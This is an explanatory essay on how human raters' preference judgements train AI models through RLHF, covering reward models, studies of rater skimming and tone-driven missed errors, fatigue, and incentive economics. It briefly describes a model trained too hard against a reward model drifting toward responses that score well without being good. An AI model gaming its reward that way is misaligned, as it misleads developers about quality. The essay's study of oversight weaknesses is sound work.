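# Human rater attention and safety in preference feedback for AI training

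## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers show people, called raters, two or more responses to the same request, record which one each rater prefers, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Some raters are employees, contractors or crowdworkers, and others are ordinary chatbot users who click on the better of two replies. The record of their choices is called preference feedback.

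The method spread because much of what developers want from a chatbot, such as tact or good sense about when to refuse, is easier to recognise than to write down as a formula. Raters can therefore only pass on what they recognise. They often work quickly, on long responses about subjects they don't know well, and a response that is pleasant to read can still contain a false or dangerous claim. Whether that claim affects the training depends on how much attention the rater gives it and on the rater's instructions.

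### From two responses to a trained model

Before any rater sees it, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this stage, it tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives this as a reason developers use human judgement.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the version of the method that later systems build on. They used simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Training took hundreds or thousands of hours of play, too much for a person to score, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the raters' choices and used its predictions to train the agent. Raters judged less than 1% of what the agent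 did. The method is appealing because it needs so few human judgements, but this also means that when a rater overlooks something in one clip, the second model repeats the mistake across a great many clips that nobody watched.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They describe a three-step procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

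1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters would prefer.
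3. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty held the model close to its state after step 1, because a model that trains too hard against a reward model drifts towards responses that score well without being good.

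Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, with raters judging responses from the newest version. This training had a large enough effect that raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise contests into rankings:

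P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, which estimates who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the reward model until its score differences make those choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every response's score would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the responses their contractors had written.

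Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters' mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random in 10% of cases, so even an enormous difference in scores never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. This is a sensible correction for accidental slips, but it assumes that mistakes favour neither response. If most raters overlook the same error because it sits in the more fluent of two responses, their choices will favour that response, and the formula will count this as a preference for the response with the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the rater actually used, on the examples the rater happened to see.

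Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. They depend on those choices just as much.

### Who the raters are and what they see

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. They had to pass a screening test that partly measured how well they identified potentially harmful output. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers selected crowdworkers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers guessed that people who write well also judge well, and writing was easy to assess. That guess may be good for judging tone and usefulness, but there is less reason to expect it to hold for catching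 a wrong drug dose.

Lambert reports in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on a long document of instructions and corner cases, and the ratings arrive in weekly batches. A contract of around half a million dollars is considered small. Other preference data comes from the public, such as votes by visitors to Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses.

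The rating screen tends to be simple. In Anthropic's 2022 study, workers saw two responses in an ongoing conversation and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one in sessions where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. They answered on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. HelpSteer3, a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs from the chip company Nvidia, uses a scale from −3 to 3, according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Its predecessor, HelpSteer2, also has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A false statement could lower the correctness score, but none of the five scores clearly covers whether a correct response is dangerous.

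Forms can ask for much more than this without the extra detail reaching the model. For InstructGPT, raters gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and also answered eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether the response made things up and whether it gave harmful advice. The formula that trained the reward model uses none of those answers, only which of two responses ranked higher. Lambert notes that even the eight-point scale is reduced to A or B before training. So if a rater hesitates for a long time, or chooses A with serious misgivings about its third paragraph, the training data will be the same as if the choice had been easy.

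### Where human choices still enter in 2026

Rewards now come from other sources as well as human preference. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, and much of the remaining grading is now done by AI graders, which are language models that score responses in place of human raters. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training.

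Developers still use human choices mostly where answers can't be checked automatically, as in most ordinary conversation. For its latest open models, Nvidia sends each training example to either an automatic verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also describes an "alignment teacher", a separate copy of the model that Nvidia trains mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. The final model then learns from this teacher on 20% of the prompts in one stage and 30% in the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

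Many reward models now write out their reasoning before they give a score, but they still need training data. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was rewarded during training for matching recorded rankings and helpfulness scores, which came from HelpSteer3, a subset of Arena votes and a set of synthetic safety examples. Developers can also train a model without collecting new human labels, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026). Its recipe takes rewards from an existing open reward model, so it inherits any blind spots in that model's training data. Lambert says it is not public how much of the preference data behind the leading models comes from humans and how much comes from AI.

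### Four reasons an error can go unrecorded

A safety-relevant property is a feature of a response that bears on harm, such as a false claim, dangerous help, manipulation, flattery, or unjustified confidence. Scrutiny is the time and effort a rater spends finding out whether a response has a given property. Scrutiny is specific to each property, so a rater can spend five minutes comparing the tone of two responses without checking their facts.

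Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to preserve green beans in jars. Response A is warm and well organised. It explains how to trim the beans, sterilise the jars and leave the right gap under the lid, then advises boiling the sealed jars for 40 minutes and keeping them in a cupboard for up to a year. Response B is shorter and rather stiff, and says that beans need a pressure canner. Following Response A could kill someone, because the spores of the bacterium that causes botulism survive boiling water, beans are not acidic enough to stop them growing in a sealed jar, and the food may look and smell normal. If a rater picks A, the dataset gains one line, "A preferred to B", and training on it pushes the reward model to give slightly higher scores to friendly canning advice that leaves out the pressure canner. At least four different things could explain the rater's choice.

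**The rater was not asked about safety.** Perhaps the instructions were to choose the clearer response, and A is clearer. Raters sometimes consider safety anyway, but they don't have to. Researchers may also leave the question out deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", then replaced that item with narrower ones because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Where this is the cause, the remedy is to change the question or the instructions, because giving raters more time would only produce a more careful judgement of clarity.

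**The rater did not notice.** The 40 minutes of boiling are mentioned in half a sentence in the middle of a long response, and the rater was skimming. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described this problem early, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even raters who have all the information in front of them can miss part of it because their time, attention or care is limited. This was hardly a problem in the original experiments. Raters answered in three to five seconds on average, but each clip lasted two seconds at most and contained little to miss. With text, the remedy is to get raters to read the important parts more closely, through shorter items, a marker on the doubtful claim, or pay and deadlines that don't punish slow reading.

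**The rater could not verify it.** This rater does stop to question the boiling step, but she knows nothing about food preservation and has another 30 pairs to finish. She can guess, or she can go by how confident the response sounds, which favours A. Concentrating harder won't help her. She needs a reliable source, a tool, more time to use them, or a colleague who knows the subject. Failing that, she needs a way to say that she cannot tell, because a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" records her guess as a preference. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data.

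One result from InstructGPT is consistent with this. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where a rater can check the response against the source, the trained models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 did (21% vs. 41%). This is only suggestive, because the models also became more truthful on general questions where no source was provided.

**The rater noticed and did not mind.** A rater may know that beans should be canned in a pressure canner and still prefer a response that says to boil them, because it is nicer to read and his grandmother boiled hers for 40 years without poisoning anyone. Or he may mind personally but have instructions to put helpfulness first. When the criteria conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in InstructGPT's training data but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful rater following both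 sets of instructions could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders. More time or expertise wouldn't help, because the rater already has the facts. The developer has to decide how much safety should count and write that into the instructions, or make it a veto criterion, so that a safety fault rejects a response whatever its other merits. Sometimes the developer should leave the rater's choice alone, because RLHF is partly meant to capture people's views about which risks are acceptable, although a rater who accepts a risk of botulism is accepting it on behalf of someone else.

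The recorded line is identical in all four cases, so a developer has to go back to the rater to find out which remedy is needed. A simple way is to point to the boiling step and ask whether it is safe. A rater who answers "I don't know" could not verify it, and one who answers "No, and I missed that" failed to notice the problem. If the rater answers "No, I saw that", the developer can repeat the comparison with an instruction that safety counts. A rater who then switches to B had not been asked to consider safety before, and one who still picks A doesn't mind the danger.

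## What raters read, skip and misjudge

A rater can't always explain why she missed an error, because she may not know which sentences she skipped. Some researchers have therefore tracked raters' mouse or eye movements as they read. Others have compared raters' judgements with those of people who checked more carefully, or with the same raters' judgements of similar items.

### How far raters read

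The most detailed record is PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from the "helpful" portion of Anthropic's 2022 preference data and recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. Each person judged ten pairs, so every pair had three raters. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, which let the software log how long they spent on each word.

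Participants spent at least 160 milliseconds on about 55% of the words in the responses. Some of this skipping is normal, because people pass quickly over words like "the" in any kind of reading. The position of the skipped words matters more than the total. Participants rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, and they skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped an average of about 22 words in the response they rejected and about 16 in the one they chose, even though the rejected responses were slightly shorter. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. Raters may also reject a response partly because they never reached its best part.

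Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they ended up choosing in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, apparently as a final check before submitting. This is mildly good news for safety, because a missed hazard does the most damage in the chosen response. But raters who have nearly decided may be trying to confirm their choice rather than find faults in it.

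The three raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more and read a little more slowly, probably because they were unsure. The two groups read almost the same share of the words (58% vs. 57%), so raters who skimmed agreed with others about as often as raters who didn't. The researchers conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the ratings. For safety, though, agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy, because two raters who both stop reading before a dangerous sentence can agree with each other and both be wrong.

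Attention doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In one example from the dataset, the prompt asked for interesting ways to flavour beef patties, and one response claimed that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The participant lingered on that phrase but chose the response anyway.

PreferRead has several limits:

- Reading through a blurred screen is slower than normal reading. In a pilot, seven participants complained about this, while others said it helped them concentrate. The method could therefore have increased skipping or reduced it.
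- The researchers used only the "helpful" data and asked which response was more helpful. Participants could give "less harmful" as a reason, but only after they had chosen.
- They left out the longest tenth of the items. The responses averaged around 140 words, which is short for a chatbot today, and came from the much weaker models of 2022.
- Nobody planted errors in the text, so the data shows which words people skipped and not which hazards they missed.

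Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record 24 participants in a laboratory for their *OASST-ETC Dataset*. All of the participants had at least a master's degree. They read short answers, 58 words long on average, rated each one separately and then picked the better of the two. Their eyes never settled on about half of the words. They spent longer on each word of the rejected answers than of the preferred ones and looked at those words more often, but the differences were small, around a fifth of a standard deviation.

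I think this is compatible with PreferRead, even though the rejected response got less attention there. Clumsy writing takes more effort per word, so a rater can struggle with the opening of a bad response and then give up on the rest. In the eye-tracking study each answer fitted on one screen, so there was little to skip. The labels also differ. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, so some participants will have liked the answer labelled "rejected". Participants could also decline up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they didn't know enough about the subject, which removed many of the cases where a rater would have had to guess.

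*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Crowdworkers questioned chatbots about topics they wanted to learn about and then judged the answers, while ordinary webcams tracked where they looked as they read. Webcams locate a reader's gaze less precisely than laboratory equipment, but the broad pattern was similar. The early part of a response got the most attention, and people spent a larger share of their time there when the response was longer. Readers varied a lot. Some read at a steady pace to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read the response at all. This variation remained after the researchers removed 24 of their 83 workers based on checks of how much they had read and the summaries they wrote.

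### A hazard in the last paragraph

None of these researchers tested whether raters miss a hazard at the end of a long answer, so the following is inference. Suppose the friendly Response A in the example about preserving green beans gives the dangerous advice to boil the jars in its final paragraph, after 400 words of sound advice. A rater is less likely to read that paragraph than the first one. How much this matters depends on which response she prefers by then. If she already dislikes A, she will reject it whether or not she sees the boiling step. If she likes A, she will probably read more of it and may look at it again, which gives her some chance of catching the problem. If she misses it, her choice counts in favour of the dangerous advice.

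Raters can also miss a response's strengths, and this error is harder to notice. Suppose Response B explains only in its last sentence that boiling doesn't kill botulism spores. A rater who has already decided that B is duller may stop reading before then, and B gets no credit for the warning that makes it the better answer. Raters could miss many warnings this way, because chatbots often put their caveats at the end.

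How much the position of an error affects raters' choices is unknown, but it would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could place the same false sentence at the start, middle or end of otherwise identical responses, show each version to different raters, and count how many still prefer that response. Responses of several hundred words would be worth testing because existing studies provide the least evidence about them.

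### Confident errors

Raters can also read a false sentence and believe it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how far this depends on tone. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Instructions hidden from the raters told the models to sound cautious and unsure in some cases, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers marked the responses for several kinds of error. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 themselves to better estimate the true number of errors.

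The table shows the share of responses that contained a factual error and the share that misstated something in the request, for example by changing a detail of an article they were asked to summarize. It excludes refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual error, according to crowdworkers | Factual error, according to researchers | Misstated the request, according to crowdworkers | Misstated the request, according to researchers |
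|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

In responses written with no instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. In the authoritative responses, they reported about an eleventh as many. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers' reports would have ranked the three tones for accuracy in exactly the wrong order.

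The precise numbers are somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. They also knew what they were testing, which could have biased their judgments. The crowdworkers' figures use the majority vote of several people, so an error that only one of them caught could be left out of the total. Majority voting probably explains part of the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew with confidence.

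The crowdworkers were paying at least some attention. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes showing them a response that the model had written for a different request, and the workers rated it below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. The instructions also told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid £0.60 per pair and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. Noticing that a response answers the wrong question takes only a few seconds, while looking up a single date can easily take a minute.

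The attention check also revealed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the scores on separate criteria. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the mismatched responses, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A competent tone may have a similar effect, creating a good general impression that leads raters to assume the facts are right.

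In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much each kind of error affected a single score for overall quality. One group marked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, and another scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

The people giving overall scores may not have noticed the errors, so this result doesn't show that they care little about accuracy. The researchers relied on crowdworkers to identify which responses contained errors, but their own tone experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. Many of the responses they counted as accurate were therefore probably wrong, which makes factual errors appear to lower overall scores less than they do. The result also doesn't show how much harmful content affects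 overall scores, because fewer than 1% of the responses contained any.

These findings all come from 2023 models. Current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like summarising an article, so the error rates in the table are out of date. I expect the effect of tone to last longer, because it depends on readers. The errors current models still make may also be harder to find. Chang and colleagues note that the chatbots in their study usually made no errors that would be obvious to someone new to the topic.

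More recent tests point in the same direction, though less directly. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) looks at advice for people who are abused through technology, for example by a partner who uses a phone or a tracking device to control them. Most participants felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers in which experts had found faults. This is worrying because bad advice on this subject could put someone in danger. But participants rated their confidence and how hard the advice would be to follow, which isn't the same as looking for errors, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people assess model outputs over three rounds, also reports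 that users tend to overestimate how reliable the answers are. Repeating the tone experiment on current models would settle the question, but neither study did this.

### Inconsistent harm ratings

There is some evidence that raters don't miss hazards at random, so developers may not be able to cancel out the mistakes by collecting more ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that much preference feedback doesn't reflect real preferences, analysed a dataset called PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

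The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. According to the appendix, 17 requests flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, so I would treat the percentage as approximate.

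The result sounds as though careless raters let harmful requests through. Whether it means that depends on what "consistent" means here, and the definition is an unusual one. No rater scored the same request twice. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated this for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the same rater's scores over random sets of requests

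A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in general. If the value is well below 1, the rater gives similar scores to everything in the theme.

Suppose a theme contains five requests. One rater thinks all five are dangerous and scores each of them 90. Another would agree, but she skims, misses the danger in two of them, and gives 90, 90, 90, 10 and 10. Her scores vary more, and her average falls to 58. Patchy attention would therefore produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues found. But a third rater might read every word, decide that two of the requests are harmless because the person is asking how to avoid the danger, and give the same scores. On this measure he is as inconsistent as the rater who skimmed, although he has made the finest distinctions of the three.

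A developer who filters out inconsistent raters would lose both. The data would improve in one respect and worsen in the other, and the resulting model might simply refuse more. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

PluriHarms also offers something closer to a real test of consistency, a few pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. Two of them ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 24% of raters scored these more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. The figure was 22% for two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, and only 5% for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied. This looks to me like a lack of knowledge as much as a lack of attention. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor has to go by how alarming the words sound. The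 comparison isn't quite fair, though, because almost everyone scored the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, and it's easy to score plainly harmless questions consistently.

In another dataset, PRISM, the same rater sometimes scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the score had moved by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, and only four to confusion or careless reading. In the remaining case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view.

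I find this breakdown less convincing than the examples. The researchers sorted the cases by the content of each exchange and acknowledge that they couldn't observe what the raters were thinking. A person who drags a slider without looking would also give "Hello" a 10 one day and a 100 the next. Still, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) independently supports the idea that some raters have no firm preference. When researchers secretly swapped raters' choices, 39 of 50 raters never noticed.

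Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention explains their results, and reply that the inconsistencies remain among raters who pass attention checks and depend on wording and subject matter. Neither point rules inattention out. The crowdworkers in the tone experiment passed nearly all their attention checks and still missed most of the factual errors, because such checks catch only people who aren't reading at all. Inattention would also depend on the subject, because technical requests take more effort to understand. The length of the material does count against skimming. These raters were judging requests, most of them a sentence or two long, rather than responses, so they had no long ending to skip.

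Inattention, lack of knowledge and real differences of opinion probably all contribute. As with the canning advice, a developer would have to go back to the raters to tell these causes apart. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring a different kind of person.

### Fatigue and repeated labels

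Attention can also decline over the course of a job. PreferRead couldn't detect this, because each participant judged only ten pairs, while contractors may rate responses for weeks. The most detailed recent evidence comes from a simpler task, labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) recorded the time of every label as three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language.

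Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The students also began to give the same label several times in a row, which the researchers call autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and two of the three students produced more runs of five or more.

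The increase in runs is real but small. Most of the tweets were negative or neutral, so a careful person labelling them in random order would produce runs of identical labels averaging about 1.6. Only the last batches exceed that, and only slightly. The drop in agreement is harder to dismiss, and tweet length doesn't explain it.

Speed was a poor sign that raters were tired. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up mostly early on, while their agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply later, after their pace had levelled off. They also spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

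The three students' agreement was nearly perfect (98) when they all labelled a tweet within the same minute, but fell to 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who work at the same time have similar energy and judge borderline cases similarly. They also point out that the later batches fell in a period of tests and deadlines, when the students spread the work over many more days. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting in the same room and talking about it. With only three people, it's hard to separate fatigue from exam stress or from one student's change of habits.

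There is very little evidence of this kind on preference feedback itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that rating quality declined over long sessions of comparing responses, and fastest when raters simply chose between two responses. But each group had only five raters, and the experiment was meant to promote a new rating method, which performed best.

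I suspect fatigue harms safety in preference feedback more than the tweet data suggest. Labelling a tweet takes one quick judgement, so a tired rater has little to skip. When comparing two long responses, she can skip the slow steps, such as reading to the end or looking up a dose, and still have an opinion about which response is nicer. Her choices might then agree with other people's as often as before. Testing this would require records of when each rater made each judgement, and some items rated twice by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack this information.

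## How pay, time limits and checks decide where effort goes

Raters may skip slow steps even when they aren't tired. Looking up a dose takes time, and if nobody ever finds out whether a rater did it, her only reward is knowing she did the work properly. Two economic models describe this kind of choice. Rational inattention concerns how closely a person looks before deciding, and the multitask model describes how a worker divides effort among the parts of a job when the employer can measure only some of them.

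### What a safety check earns

According to the theory of rational inattention, a rater examines a property of a response only while the expected gain from looking outweighs the time and effort it takes. The following example uses invented numbers to show how far apart the two can be.

Suppose it takes 60 seconds to find out whether a piece of advice is dangerous. For a rater whose time is worth $18 an hour, this costs $0.30. In 2% of pairs, one response contains a hazard that should decide the comparison. The organisers audit 5% of items and deduct $5 for each missed hazard they find. Checking raises the chance of catching a hazard by 0.8, say from 0.1 to 0.9. On an average pair, the check then earns:

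0.02 × 0.05 × 0.8 × $5 = $0.004

The check costs 75 times what it earns, so a rater who cares only about money will skip it. At these rates, she could justify less than one second of looking. Even if the organisers audited every item, the check would earn only $0.08, still less than it costs. For the check to break even with 5% audits, they would have to raise the deduction to $375 per miss.

The main obstacle is that hazards are rare, so nearly every check finds nothing. Organisers can change this with known-answer items, which are tasks whose correct answer they already know, mixed in with the ordinary ones. If 10% of the items are known-answer items containing a hazard, and the organisers score all of them, the check earns:

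0.10 × 1 × 0.8 × $5 = $0.40

Checking is now worth the rater's effort, and the break-even point is when 7.5% of items are planted. This only works if she can't recognise the planted items. If she can, she will check those and skip the rest, where checking still earns less than half a cent. The organisers also need some known-answer items without a hazard, because otherwise a rater could pass by calling everything dangerous.

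Who pays the $0.30 also matters. A rater who gets $0.60 per pair and spends two minutes on each earns $18 an hour. If she adds a one-minute check to every pair, she earns $12 an hour. A rater on an hourly wage with no quota loses nothing by checking, because the developer pays for the extra minute. One check in about 62 catches a hazard that the rater would otherwise have missed, so each hazard caught this way costs $18.75. A developer who would pay $20 to keep one dangerous preference out of the training data may still pay raters per pair, so that they lose almost 30 cents for each check.

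Plenty of raters check anyway, because they are conscientious or curious. The arithmetic only shows how little help they get from the pay scheme.

### Why rare hazards get so little attention

The general version of this calculation appears in a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), *Rational Inattention*. A person doesn't know the true state of the world, x, and has to choose an action, y. She decides how much to learn about x so as to maximise:

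expected U(y, x) − λ · I(y; x)

For a rater, x is which response is really better, including any hazard, and y is the response she picks. U is what she gets from that choice. I(y; x) is the mutual information between x and y, which measures how closely her choices track the truth and therefore how much she must have learned. It is zero if she picks without reading. λ is the time and effort she needs to get a unit of information.

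The best strategy under this cost is to choose option i with probability:

P(i | x) = P(i) · exp(U(i, x)/λ) / Σ_j P(j) · exp(U(j, x)/λ)

P(i) is how often she picks option i overall. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula. When the stakes rise or information becomes easier to get, her choices follow the truth more closely. Her remaining mistakes are mostly about things that weren't worth the effort of learning.

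A person who is already fairly sure of the answer may not look at all. The threshold is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the rater either accepts the more pleasant response or rejects it as dangerous, and being right rather than wrong is worth the same amount, G, either way. If a share p of the pleasant responses are dangerous, the model's conditions for an optimal choice imply that she looks only if:

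G/λ > ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the responses are dangerous, the right-hand side is zero, so she always looks at least a little. At 10% it is 2.2, and at 2% it is 3.9. The same person on the same pay might therefore search for a common hazard and ignore a rare one completely. Known-answer items help twice here, since they raise both the stakes and the share of items in which there is something to find. (Even raters who are trying hard tend to miss rare hazards, which is a separate problem.)

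This model assumes that the rater knows roughly how common hazards are and what a check would reveal, but a new rater may know neither. Someone who has never heard of botulism in home canning can't judge whether checking for it is worth the effort.

The model also assumes that every unit of information takes the same effort to acquire, although raters have at least two different things to learn. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates the effort of finding out what an option contains from the effort of finding out which option suits the circumstances. In his example, a person buying health insurance may not understand what the plans cover and also doesn't know how healthy she will be. Clearer descriptions of the plans help only with the first problem. The distinction is much like the one between a rater failing to notice the boiling step and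 being unable to verify it.

In Engh's model, people sometimes unknowingly choose an option that is worse in every circumstance, because ruling it out completely would take too much effort. A rater's vote for a dangerous response is therefore weak evidence that she didn't mind the danger.

### Rewarding the part of the job that is easy to measure

Raters also have to divide their effort between several things, such as tone, accuracy, safety and speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs like this. Their worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a personal cost C(t). The employer can't see the effort, only noisy measurements of some of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each measured task. If the worker does some of every task, her effort settles where:

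α_i = ∂C/∂t_i

The rater keeps adding effort to a task until the pay for a little more effort only just makes up for the burden of it. Zuo (2024) derives the same condition for a recent version of the model in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*.

A rater's tasks often draw on the same limited supply of attention. A minute of work is then equally demanding whichever task she does, so she will do two tasks only if they pay the same rate. Suppose a developer pays raters for speed and has no measure of how carefully they check for safety. Safety checks then earn nothing, so all the paid effort goes into speed. Raising the speed bonus or measuring speed more precisely can't shift any of that effort to safety.

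Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore conclude that if an essential task can't be measured, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for anything, even if the other tasks are easy to measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach what was in the test. For raters, the equivalent would be an hourly wage with no reward for volume.

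The conclusion depends on the assumption that people will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks. This seems plausible for a rater who is treated reasonably and given clear instructions, but less so for an anonymous crowdworker who is doing several jobs at once.

Rewarding a measured task doesn't always harm the unmeasured ones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best pay rate on a measured task 1, alongside an unmeasured task 2, the numerator is:

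B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₂₂ is how quickly task 2 becomes more tiring as effort on it increases. C₁₂ is how much more tiring extra effort on task 2 becomes as effort on task 1 increases. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete, which lowers the best rate, possibly below zero, and negative if they help each other, which raises it.

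A rater's effort on one task can help with another or take time away from it. Judging whether a response is complete requires reading to the end, which makes the rater more likely to come across a hazard in the last paragraph. Rewarding good judgements of completeness could therefore also lead to some safety scrutiny. Looking up a canning time, however, helps with almost nothing else on the form, so it takes time away from every other task the rater is paid for.

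Employers can also strengthen the incentive for a task by removing rewards for whatever competes with it. Dropping a speed bonus for raters may do more for safety than adding a small safety bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One group of raters could be paid per item to judge tone and format, while another is paid by the hour to look for hazards.

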